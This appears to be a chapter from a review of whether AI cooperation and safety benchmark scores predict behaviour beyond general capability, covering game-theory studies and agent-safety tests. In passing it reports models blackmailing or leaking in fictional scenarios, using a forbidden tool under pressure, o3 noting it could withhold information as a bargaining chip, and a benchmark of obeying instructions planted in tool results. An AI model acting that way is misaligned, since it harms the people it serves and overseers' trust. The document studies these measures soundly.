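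A high correlation may also mean that greater capability improves the property being measured. A model that knows more will probably repeat fewer misconceptions, and TruthfulQA may measure that improvement correctly. For a hospital choosing a system to answer patients' questions, it doesn't matter whether fewer false answers come from better knowledge or greater honesty. If capability does improve the property, the benchmark is valid but adds little for anyone who already has a capability score.

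Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve with capability, but they are concerned about incentives. Researchers and companies compete on popular benchmarks. If a safety score rises with scale, the easiest way to raise it is to build a larger model, which a company probably wanted to do anyway. The larger model will also know more about weapons, so its overall risk may not fall. Ren and colleagues would rather safety researchers worked on problems that scale won't solve, and want the makers of new safety benchmarks to report the correlation with capability.

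Researchers could instead keep a correlated benchmark and agree to use it only to compare safety methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues think such agreements seldom last. Early research on classifying blurred or noisy images used scores adjusted for general accuracy, but later researchers returned to unadjusted scores. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that research on detecting unfamiliar inputs has continued to compare methods on the same model, but they prefer benchmarks with the adjustment built in, such as calibration error, which leaves out the refinement part of the Brier score.

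Their argument is persuasive about what to research but weaker about which tests to run. A developer might keep TruthfulQA because capability predicts it so well, since a new model that scored far below the prediction would deserve investigation. The useful information would be the gap between the actual and predicted scores. Desai and colleagues suggest that future studies subtract general ability from every benchmark before comparing them, which their own study did not do. The remainder would combine disposition, narrower skills and noise, and researchers would need data on how the models behave outside the benchmark to tell these apart.

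## Whether cooperation scores reflect capability

Researchers usually score cooperation by how often a model chooses the action that helps the group, or by how much a group of models achieves together. Both kinds of score reflect skill at coordinating with others, which is part of capability, and the inclination to do so, which is a disposition. A correlation between cooperation scores and capability is therefore hard to interpret until researchers separate skill from inclination.

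An AI model can score low on cooperation because it misunderstands the rules or because it chooses to take more than an equal share. Suppose two boats share a fishery with 100 tonnes of fish. Each boat can take up to 50 tonnes a season, but if together they take more than 70, the stock collapses and both earn nothing. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses a game with these limits. A researcher puts a model in charge of one boat and scores it by how often it takes no more than an equal share, 35 tonnes. A weak model takes 50 because it mistakes the joint limit of 70 for its own. A strong model notices that the other boat always takes 20, so it takes the remaining 50. Both models score zero.

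A perfect score is just as ambiguous. A weak model may take 10 tonnes because it has lost track of the rules. A strong model with no concern for the other boat may take 35 because its partner always takes 35 and one more tonne would ruin them both. Greater capability can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on the partner and the payoffs. Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking models about the rules, controlling what the partner does, or changing the payoffs so that restraint no longer benefits the model.

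### Intelligence and personality in repeated games

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, compared ability and disposition as predictors of cooperation in people. The figures here come from their 2016 working paper, revised in 2017. They recruited 792 students, measured their reasoning ability and personality, and had them return two days later to play games for money. Some sessions included only students with high reasoning scores or only students with low ones. Other sessions grouped students by agreeableness or conscientiousness, or mixed them.

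The main game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each chose to cooperate or defect. Each earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again. Even a selfish player had good reason to keep cooperating, because defecting on a cooperating partner gained 2 points immediately but risked losing 23 points a round, for an average of three more rounds, if the partner stopped cooperating.

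Intelligence affected cooperation far more than personality did in the long run. Groups with high and low intelligence scores cooperated at similar rates in the first five matches, but by the end cooperation had reached 80% to 90% in the high-scoring groups and was still about 40% in the low-scoring ones. Agreeable groups were about 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round, but this difference faded. Conscientious groups cooperated less, which Proto and colleagues traced to cautiousness, one part of that trait. Cautious people may have been reluctant to cooperate with somebody who might defect.

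The more intelligent players' advantage looks mostly like skill. After a round in which both players had cooperated, people with lower intelligence scores were more likely to defect, which cost them money. Players with higher and lower scores gave similar answers when asked afterwards whether they cooperated because it felt right or made them feel nice. Intelligence also made little difference in a game where nobody could gain in the short run by breaking a successful pattern.

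The more intelligent players' cooperation depended on how likely the game was to continue. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round from 75% to 50%, the more and less intelligent groups cooperated at similarly low rates, apart from one unusual session. The payoffs help explain this. If every other player either always defects or cooperates until a partner defects, then with a 75% chance of another round, cooperating earns more than defecting when at least 16% of the others are conditional cooperators. That threshold rises to 38% when the chance of another round is 50%.

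In this experiment, average cooperation over a whole session would therefore reflect intelligence more than agreeableness, while the first move would reflect agreeableness more. Cooperation also depends on what players expect of their partners. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players had less trust in less intelligent partners.

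### Developer, size and reasoning

Affonso ran the largest of the AI studies, with 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. The cooperation score is the share of rounds in which a model cooperated, averaged over ten of the games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three games in which players pay into a common fund. Scores ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Models differed much less in games that required coordination or strategic reasoning.

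Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation does, but reports only each developer's average and range, not the share of variance that each factor explains. In a rough check using the 25 models' individual scores, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variance. Sorting the models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average, so the developer effect is weaker than the 40% suggests. Splitting the models into two groups, the nine that Affonso calls frontier models and the 16 mostly cheaper ones, accounts for 36%, compared with about 4% for a random split. The frontier models cooperated 55% of the time on average and the others 30%.

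The two groups also faced different opponents, so that gap can't be attributed to capability alone. The frontier models played only against scripted strategies, such as one that copies its opponent's previous move, while the cheaper models also played one another. Claude Opus 4.6's partner had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5's partner. Both models nearly always defected after their partner did. If they had faced the same mix of moves, the 32-point gap between them would have shrunk to between 12 and 17 points. This adjustment may overcorrect, because a cooperative model draws more cooperation from partners who reciprocate.

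Comparing models tested under the same conditions gives better evidence that size affects cooperation within a family. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated 38.5% of the time and the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%. But newer models were not consistently more cooperative than older ones. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57%. Capability presumably rose in both lines, so it can't explain both trends. Affonso says that capability benchmarks can't reveal a model's strategic tendencies, but the study includes no capability scores, so it doesn't test this claim.

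Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Corrupted by Reasoning* whether training models to reason makes them selfish. They had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to contribute to a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven agents shared one fund, each token contributed returned 0.23 tokens to the contributor. An agent therefore earned most by contributing nothing, although everyone would have earned more if all contributed fully than if no one did. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another.

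Four conventional models contributed an average of 15.4 tokens, and five reasoning models or settings averaged 9.5. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed only 5.4 and wrote in some rounds that free-riding would maximise its own payoff. But reasoning may not have caused the difference. The reasoning models all came from OpenAI, and one of them, o3-mini, contributed more at higher reasoning settings, with 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the last figure comes from a single run. Affonso compared conventional and reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and found differences of no more than 2 percentage points. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than its conventional model V3.

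Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also mention GovSim, an earlier experiment in which smaller models used up a shared resource despite good intentions. That result fits the fishery example, where an agent needs arithmetic and foresight to avoid disaster. In a public goods game, by contrast, a better understanding of the payoffs may show an agent that it can earn more by contributing nothing.

### Separating skill from willingness

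*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies cooperation in a game where agents lose nothing by helping each other, so they have no selfish reason to refuse. Ten copies of a model worked together for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. Agents could request information, send it and submit finished tasks without limit. The prompt told them to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always requested the information it needed, always shared what it had and submitted tasks as soon as they were finished completed 204 tasks.

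Across eight models, the number of tasks completed correlated at .16 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, the human-vote leaderboard. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the program's total, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. Yadav and colleagues concluded that capability does not predict cooperation. But completing tasks requires both skill and willingness, so they also ran the game with half of it automated. In one version, software made every request, and each model only had to share information and submit tasks. In the other, software answered every request, and each model only had to request information and submit tasks. The table gives tasks completed as a percentage of the program's 204.

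| Model | Normal game | Requests automated, so sharing matters | Sharing automated, so asking matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly in the normal game, Gemini 2.5 Flash because it was poor at asking, though it shared readily, and o3 because it shared little, though it asked well. Across the eight models, the last two columns have a correlation of only −.17. This suggests that skill and willingness can vary separately, though eight models are too few to estimate the relationship precisely.

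The large gap between o3 and o3-mini in the normal game doesn't show that o3 was much less disposed to help, because the two were almost equal, at 15% and 17%, when only sharing mattered. It is also puzzling that automating the requests cut o3-mini's output from 50% to 17%, since it answered 95% of requests in the normal game. If o3-mini were simply not disposed to share, it should have done badly in both versions. Something about the automated requests, perhaps their number or timing, may have made them harder to handle.

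The evidence that o3 was unwilling to help is stronger. It wrote about withholding information or using it as a bargaining chip in 39% of its private notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. A small bonus for each piece of information shared nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the program's total. However, spelling out the best policy also raised its output by 83%, so part of the problem was that o3 did not consistently share information when given only a general instruction to cooperate.

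Willingness to share is also a different disposition from willingness to follow safety rules. In Sehwag and colleagues' scenarios, where agents under pressure could use a forbidden tool, o3 used it least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. In the cooperation scores discussed here, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most cooperative model and o3 one of the least. Combining the two measures into a single score for "good behaviour" would hide this reversal.

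*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied coordination between agents that have little to gain from obstructing each other. Two copies of a model each add a different feature to the same software, working separately but able to exchange messages. Software then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if both features work. In the comparison condition, one copy adds both features alone. Because both conditions use the same model, the difference in success measures how much working together reduces success, with coding ability held constant.

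Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate for one agent working alone. Sending messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly improve success. In one case, two agents agreed which lines each would change but never discussed what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand and attributed 42% to an agent ignoring what its partner had said it would do, 32% to promises that were broken or could not be checked, and 26% to poor communication.

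Most of this looks like a lack of skill, although a broken promise could also reflect a disposition to claim work that an agent hasn't done. The gap between success rates alone and in pairs doesn't fully control for capability. One small Qwen model showed almost no gap because it failed most tasks even when working alone, so a small gap can mean good coordination or poor coding. The models date from 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to how well newer models work together.

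### Fixed habits and responses to incentives

A model may contribute its share because it has weighed the consequences or because it divides things equally by habit. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tried to distinguish these explanations in 3,950 games with five models. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses all their remaining units with a probability set by the experimenters.

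If every player pays an equal share of the target, 20 units, the group reaches it and each player keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps, on average, 40 units multiplied by the chance that no disaster happens. These amounts are equal when the risk of disaster is 50%. Groups earn more on average by paying nothing when the risk is lower, and by reaching the target exactly when it is higher. At zero risk, paying helps nobody, so neither caution nor concern for others can justify it.

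The table gives the average amount each player paid when copies of the same model played together under a neutrally worded prompt. In the last three columns, the prompt added that the player cared only about its own final cash payoff.

| Model | Zero risk, no goal stated | Zero risk, own payoff as goal | 10% risk, own payoff as goal | 90% risk, own payoff as goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
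| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When the prompt stated no goal, four of the five models contributed about as much at zero risk as at any other risk level. When prompted to care only about their own payoff, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped contributing at zero risk but still contributed a full share at 10% risk, as an extremely cautious player might. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

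Misunderstanding doesn't fully explain these habits. The strategy that earns more differs between low and high risk. When asked separately which strategy earned more, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually answered correctly, but they kept paying about the same amount in the game. Correct answers were also a poor predictor of behavior in Sehwag and colleagues' scenarios.

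Huynh and colleagues also placed models with five scripted partners who never paid anything, which put the target out of reach. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each still paid another 11 or 12 units on average after this had become certain. An inclination to help the group can't explain these payments, since the money could no longer help anyone. But the prompt didn't display the running total, so the models may have added up wrongly, and even this test does not completely separate habit from lack of skill.

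The last round of a repeated game is another check, because a player who cooperates only to keep a partner's goodwill has no reason to cooperate then. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, so its earlier cooperation looks strategic. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56% of the time in round nine and 57% in round ten. It may have been more inclined to cooperate for its own sake, or, as Affonso concedes, it may not have reasoned that defecting in the last round would be profitable. These figures come from small numbers of games, but they show how two fairly high cooperation scores can reflect different motives.

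### Why the results differ

The studies use "cooperation" to mean different things, and the choice of score can reverse a ranking. In Huynh and colleagues' game, Grok 4.20 paid the most and its groups always reached the target, so it would score well on generosity or success. But it also earned the least because it overpaid so much. At zero risk, Qwen3-235B paid 18 of the 20 units needed, and it paid similar amounts at other risk levels. Yet its groups reached the target in only 2% of games because it usually stopped paying in the last round. A researcher who scored only success would rate it as almost completely uncooperative.

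The effect of capability should also depend on what cooperation requires. In CooperBench, a more capable agent can work out how its partner's code will affect its own. It can also work out that keeping a partner's trust increases its total payoff in a prisoner's dilemma with a good chance of another round, and that contributing loses money in a public goods game without punishment. An average over many games, like Affonso's, may combine positive and negative effects of capability.

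Cooperation scores depend partly on the prompt, because a model has to infer its goal if nobody states one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left the goal out, so a model that tried to maximise its own earnings in their game may have been selfish, or it may have assumed that it was meant to do so. In Huynh and colleagues' game, adding one statement about the goal cut Claude Haiku 4.5's payments at zero risk from 18.0 units to 0.3. That drop is about as large as the gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna when no goal was stated. Yadav and colleagues told agents to maximise the group's revenue, so their score partly measures whether a model follows instructions.

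The choice of models can also create or hide a relationship between capability and cooperation. In the version of Yadav and colleagues' game where only sharing mattered, the four OpenAI models scored between 15% and 30%, and the four models from other developers scored between 71% and 99%. Such differences could easily hide an effect of capability among models from the same developer. With only eight models, the correlation of .16 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.61 to .78. The data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction, so they don't justify concluding that capability does not predict cooperation.

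### Independence from capability is not incremental validity

Even if cooperation scores were unrelated to capability, they might not improve a developer's predictions. As with any disposition score, the improvement also depends on how well they predict an outside criterion, such as how rarely agents that share computing time take more than their allocation.

None of the five AI studies compared cooperation scores with conduct outside its own experiment. CooperBench comes closest to real work because its agents write code for real software projects, but its score is their success on those tasks. The study did not use an earlier measure of cooperation to predict which models would succeed. Affonso, Yadav and colleagues, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues measured cooperation only within their own games.

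Huynh and colleagues tested the same models with different partners, and good results in one setting did not always carry over. Groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When one of the six players was Qwen3-235B, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, mostly because Qwen stopped contributing in the last round. A developer who tested only copies of the same model together would not have seen this problem.

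The human experiment separated predictor from criterion more clearly than the AI studies do. Proto and colleagues tested reasoning and personality on one day and observed cooperation on a later day, so they could see how well each trait predicted cooperation. In the AI studies, the cooperation score is the predictor in question, and how much it predicts beyond capability has not been measured.

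## Tests of whether AI disposition scores predict behaviour beyond capability

Few AI studies include a disposition score, a capability score and an outside criterion for the same models. Wang and colleagues have all three for about 20 models. They found only one case in which a disposition score clearly improved prediction beyond capability, and in that case the predictor and the criterion were tests that measure nearly the same thing. Other researchers have used cooperation games to predict teamwork, or tried to forecast which questions a model will get wrong.

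### Agent-safety scores and success at ordinary tasks

Wang and colleagues considered a developer who chooses a model for an agent based on one safety score. They ran agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of what other agents did. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions planted in the results its tools return. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks that take several steps. A fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, produced scores for only five models, too few to use.

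They also measured three kinds of outside behaviour: success on 40 customer-service tasks in a simulated shop, avoidance of blackmail and leaking in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios, and refusal of harmful requests worded to get round a model's safeguards.

For each pair of safety score and outcome, the researchers calculated a partial rank correlation, adjusting for scores on MMLU and GPQA, neither of which tests tool use. To see what chance could produce, they shuffled the adjusted outcome ranks among the models 99,999 times and counted how often the shuffled data gave a correlation as strong as the real one.

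In the table, a higher score always means better or safer behaviour. The first row gives the correlation between capability and each outcome, and the other rows are adjusted for capability. Each figure comes from 19 to 21 models.

| Score | Task success | Avoiding misconduct in fictional scenarios | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | .60 | −.44 | .08 |
| R-Judge, share of safe records judged safe | −.09 | .37 | −.11 |
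| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | .19 | .04 | −.20 |
| InjecAgent | .16 | .28 | .21 |
| AgentHarm | −.23 | .13 | .72 |

Capability predicted success in the simulated shop fairly well, and adding any one safety score did not significantly improve the prediction. The largest adjusted correlation was −.23, for AgentHarm, which would raise R² by about .03. In a panel this small, adding a random variable would raise R² by slightly more than that on average. But the estimates are imprecise. When Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers, the 95% interval for AgentHarm ran from −.79 to .23, so a useful relationship could still exist.

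A safety benchmark can be useful without predicting success at sales work. Wang and colleagues included task success partly to check that the safety scores weren't measuring general competence, so a benchmark's maker would hope for a correlation near zero between the two. Temperament likewise added nothing to predictions of soldiers' technical skill. Outcomes that involve harm are a fairer test of what safety scores can add.

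Some of these figures also depend on how the researchers scored unusable responses. On InjecAgent, Llama 3.1 8B gave a usable response to only 116 of 300 items and resisted the planted instruction in 32% of those. Its score would be 74% if unusable responses counted as safe and 12% if they counted as obeying the instruction. More capable models gave more usable responses, so the scoring rule affects how much the score reflects capability. Across the three scoring rules, InjecAgent's adjusted correlation with task success ranged from .09 to .30.

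### Two tests of harmful compliance

The only large correlation in the table is .72, between AgentHarm and the refusal of harmful requests. Capability alone accounted for less than 1% of the variance in refusals, and adding AgentHarm would raise that to about 52%. Shuffled data almost never produced a correlation this strong (p = .0005).

Both tests measure whether a model goes along with a request to do harm. In AgentHarm the model uses tools to work through a task, while in the other test it only writes a reply. Wang and colleagues call the result convergent evidence, meaning that two measures of the same thing agree. Such agreement is weak evidence about later conduct, as it is when overt integrity tests agree with workers' own admissions. The result does not establish how often a model would help a malicious customer.

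AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a weak model that tries and fails counts as safe. This does not explain the agreement, because the adjusted correlation only fell to .67 when Wang and colleagues replaced the completion score with the share of tasks that each model refused. AgentHarm also did not simply give better safety scores to models that refuse everything. Its adjusted correlation with answering harmless requests that sound dangerous was .01, though only 17 models had scores on both tests.

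The adjusted correlation with AgentHarm depended on whether the criterion was hard enough to separate the models. Wang and colleagues first used a single wording to get round the models' safeguards. Half of the 22 models refused every request and so tied for the top score, and the correlation was .50. Averaging over three wordings separated those models, and the correlation rose to .72.

The size of the correlation is uncertain. Resampling by developer gives a 95% interval from .17 to .97. Two models have no AgentHarm score, so Wang and colleagues tried every possible pair of scores for them. The correlation stayed between .46 and .78, but for some pairs the interval included zero. OpenAI models graded both tests, so similarities in how they grade may account for some of the correlation.

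### Misconduct in fictional scenarios

More capable models tended to blackmail people or leak information more often in fictional scenarios that gave them a reason to. Mistral Large did one or the other in 85% of its decisions, compared with 1% for o3-mini. Among the 20 models measured on both customer service tasks and misconduct, capability correlated .60 with task success and −.41 with avoiding misconduct.

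Capability leaves much of the variation in misconduct unexplained, and two safety scores looked promising as additional predictors. R-Judge's adjusted correlation with avoiding misconduct was .37 when Wang and colleagues scored it by the share of safe records that a model judged safe. Taken at face value, it would raise R from .44 to about .55, nearly as much as an integrity test adds to an ability test. InjecAgent's correlation was .28. Neither correlation was significant, and R-Judge's fell from .41 on the 18 models that had completed all three benchmarks to .23 when the panel grew to 25. Wang and colleagues had decided beforehand to stop pursuing the relationship if the correlation fell below .30, so they stopped.

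The R-Judge result also depended on the scoring method. Of the benchmark's 571 records, 301 are unsafe and 270 are safe. The next table compares four ways of scoring the same answers. F1, the benchmark's official score, combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA | Adjusted correlation with avoiding misconduct, 18 models |
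|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safe records judged safe | .16 | .07 | .41 |
| Share of unsafe records flagged | .40 | .32 | −.46 |
| Balanced accuracy, the average of those two shares | .71 | .49 | .19 |
| F1 | .76 | .62 | −.29 |

A model that readily answers "unsafe" will flag more of the unsafe records and also more of the safe ones. The share of unsafe records it flags and the share of safe records it clears therefore each depend on both its skill at telling the records apart and its readiness to answer "unsafe". Balanced accuracy averages the two shares, which largely cancels the effect of readiness and leaves the effect of skill. This would explain why balanced accuracy is much more closely related to capability than either share is.

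On this reading, the opposite signs in the last column would mean that models quick to raise an alarm were also more likely to misbehave. Neither figure is significant, so the pattern could easily be chance. A researcher who reported only one of the four scores could have concluded, depending on which one, that recognising risk is associated with good conduct, bad conduct, or neither.

A worse problem with the official score, F1, is that a model can match a much more discriminating one by flagging almost every record as unsafe. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of .69. Five of the 21 models scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 4% of the safe records and flagged almost everything else, for an F1 of about .70. o3-mini discriminated much better and recognised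 97% of the safe records, but its F1 was also .70 because it missed more of the unsafe ones.

The relationship between capability and misconduct was also unstable. Wang and colleagues ran the fictional scenarios on 19 more models, where the correlation between capability and avoiding misconduct was .07. Across all 40 models it was −.16, compared with −.44 for the original 21. The mix of developers doesn't seem to explain the change, because subsets of the larger panel with the original mix had a typical correlation of −.17. But the 95% interval for the change runs from −.25 to .78, so the change may not be real. Neither the −.44 nor the −.16 is a reliable estimate of the effect of capability on misconduct.

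Models with similar scores on MMLU and GPQA can differ widely in how often they avoid misconduct. The rate was 99% of decisions for o3-mini, 70% for Grok 4.3 and 19% for DeepSeek-V3. Disposition is a plausible explanation for these differences, since static knowledge doesn't account for them, but none of the safety benchmarks has yet been shown to predict them.

### Cooperation games and team science

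*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested whether cooperation scores from games predict performance on scientific work. Each of 41 open-weight models played six games in groups of ten copies of itself. Teams of agents running on the same models then analysed scientific datasets and wrote reports while sharing a computing budget. Another language model graded each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

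The prediction equation included scores on three capability benchmarks (following instructions, knowledge and mathematics), the model's size and whether it was a reasoning model. The table shows how much each grade changed when a game score rose by one standard deviation, with everything else in the equation held constant. It omits one game, in which players contribute to a shared target, because its effects were very small.

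| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, when the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's payoff | .019 | −.039 | −.096 |
| Units drawn from a shared pool to raise the quality of one's own work | −.023 | −.162 | −.232 |
| Contribution to the group's fund | −.052 | .151 | −.268 |
| Units taken from a shared resource | −.065 | .651 | .043 |
| Units taken from a shared resource when others can punish | .020 | −.520 | .311 |

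Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative disposition is a distinct property that general ability doesn't account for. Nearly all of the effects they report are statistically significant, but cooperation doesn't consistently predict better work. Models that contributed more to the group's fund wrote less accurate and less complete reports, while those that made more effort in the first game were more accurate but finished less of the work.

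Drawing from the shared pool is the only score in the table associated with worse reports on all three grades. Kumar and colleagues treat it as a sign of greed, but the rules of the game make that label doubtful. The members' quality levels are multiplied together, and if everyone draws the same whole number of units, the groups earn their reward only when each player draws at least 6 of a possible 10. A model that draws 6 has probably understood the game, while drawing only 2 out of modesty loses the whole group its reward. The score therefore mixes calculation with disposition, as many cooperation scores do.

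Taking one standard deviation more from a shared resource predicts a .651 rise in quality, which is implausibly large on a scale from 0 to 1. In the almost identical game with punishment, it predicts a fall of .520, so a model that took one standard deviation more in both games would gain only .13. Large opposite weights like these often appear when two predictors overlap heavily and the equation relies on the small difference between them. Kumar and colleagues may be right to interpret that difference as sensitivity to punishment, but such weights tend to change a lot when the sample changes.

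The analysis also overstates statistical significance. Kumar and colleagues had 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but the game and benchmark scores differ only between the 41 models. The equation uses 11 such measures and has no term for other differences between models, so it treats many runs of one model as independent evidence about its disposition. A more convincing test would fit the equation on some models and predict the reports of others, with and without the game scores.

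Such a test seems worth doing because the games are quick to run. All six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one run of the science task.

### Dispositions that help only within a band

A correlation measures whether success tends to rise or fall as a disposition increases, so it can miss the effect of a disposition that works best in moderation, as is often the case. An assistant is dangerous if it never refuses and useless if it always does. If the models tested included as many over-cautious ones as reckless ones, and both did badly, the correlation between caution and success could be zero even though caution determined the results.

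Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, developed a formula for this situation. Item response theory normally gives the chance of success on a question as an S-shaped curve that rises with ability. They multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which makes a hill. Let θ be the model's propensity, and let l and u be the lower and upper limits of the band that suits a particular question. Then

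Chance of success = σ(k(θ − l)) × σ(k(u − θ)) / σ(kr)²

Here σ(x) is the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), r is half the width of the band, and k sets how steep the sides of the hill are. Dividing by σ(kr)² makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The value of k is a + e^(1/r) − 1, where a is the basic steepness, so narrower bands have steeper sides. Without these adjustments, a band from 0 to 1 with a steepness of 1 would give a perfectly suited model only a 39% chance of success. If the upper limit is infinite, the falling curve disappears and the formula becomes the usual one for ability.

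Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. The band for this question runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion, where negative numbers mean a liking for risk.

When a = 1, the formula gives a model at −1 a 100% chance of success, a model at 1 or −3 about 54%, and a model at 2 or −4 about 17%. A model at 0, which has no bias about risk, gets 90%. This is slightly odd, since an unbiased model should pick the option with the highest average value. It happens because the formula always peaks in the middle of the band, wherever the unbiased point is.

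The width of the band depends on how much a biased choice would cost. Suppose a model prefers red to blue and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red is enough to cause a mistake, but if the blue pot holds $200, it takes a strong preference.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mark the band for about 350 questions on each of four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red or blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. They then instructed 12 models to lean towards one end or the other to varying degrees, and used the formula to estimate each model's propensity from its answers. In most cases the estimates followed the instructions closely, with correlations of .9 or more. A few models barely responded to the instructions, such as Nemotron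 on introversion, where the correlation was .12. So the method can detect a deliberately induced disposition, at least on questions written to reveal it.

### Forecasting single answers

They next tested whether information about propensities improves forecasts of which questions a model will answer correctly. The main task had 360 questions, each with a passage. In half, the passage contained the answer, and in the other half the model was supposed to say that the question couldn't be answered. Models received instructions to be diffident, neutral or overconfident.

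A language model rated each question on 18 capability demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and amount of reading. A random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, used these ratings to predict whether the answer would be right. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then added ratings of how much ultracrepidarianism a model could show and still answer the question correctly and, in another version, the ratings for all four propensities. The figures are average AUROCs on held-out questions.

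| Instruction to the model | Capability demands only | With ultracrepidarianism | With all four propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be diffident | .686 | .703 | .689 |
| Be neutral | .673 | .689 | .693 |
| Be overconfident | .670 | .689 | .689 |

A gain of .02 in AUROC means that two more of every 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer are ordered correctly. The change varied a good deal between models. AUROC rose from .815 to .864 for an overconfident Gemma 3 and fell from .633 to .613 for an overconfident GPT-4o.

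They repeated the comparison with 12 models on six existing benchmarks not designed around a propensity, including law school and civil service exams. When the random forest was trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, adding the propensity ratings raised the AUROC by only .0015 (p = .38). The gain was .019 (p = .0068) when it predicted results on a benchmark left out of its training data, and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models.

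The second result is more useful because developers usually want forecasts for new work. Perhaps the capability ratings are enough when the random forest has already learned how a model does on a benchmark's typical questions, and the propensity ratings help only when it hasn't. The p-value calls for some caution because all 12 models answered the same questions, so their gains aren't independent, and there were only six benchmarks to hold out.

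These gains do not show that a model's disposition score predicts its behaviour, because the ratings describe the questions and the random forest did not receive the model's estimated propensity as an input. A model's disposition could affect the forecasts only through the past answers that the random forest learned from.

Suppose a passage covers the 1990s and the question asks who chaired a committee in 1987. The rating would indicate that overreaching leads to a wrong answer to this question. If the model has invented answers to similar questions before, the random forest will predict another mistake. The random forest can thus identify risky questions although nobody has measured how prone this model is to overreach.

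In the main task, the ratings may have helped mostly by identifying the questions that had no answer. The gain was almost the same when the models had been told to be neutral (.016) as when they had been told to be diffident (.017) or overconfident (.019). If the ratings worked mainly by picking up the induced disposition, one might expect a larger difference between these conditions. Even a large difference would have come from models that researchers had told to adopt a disposition, which is a much easier case than the differences between models as released.

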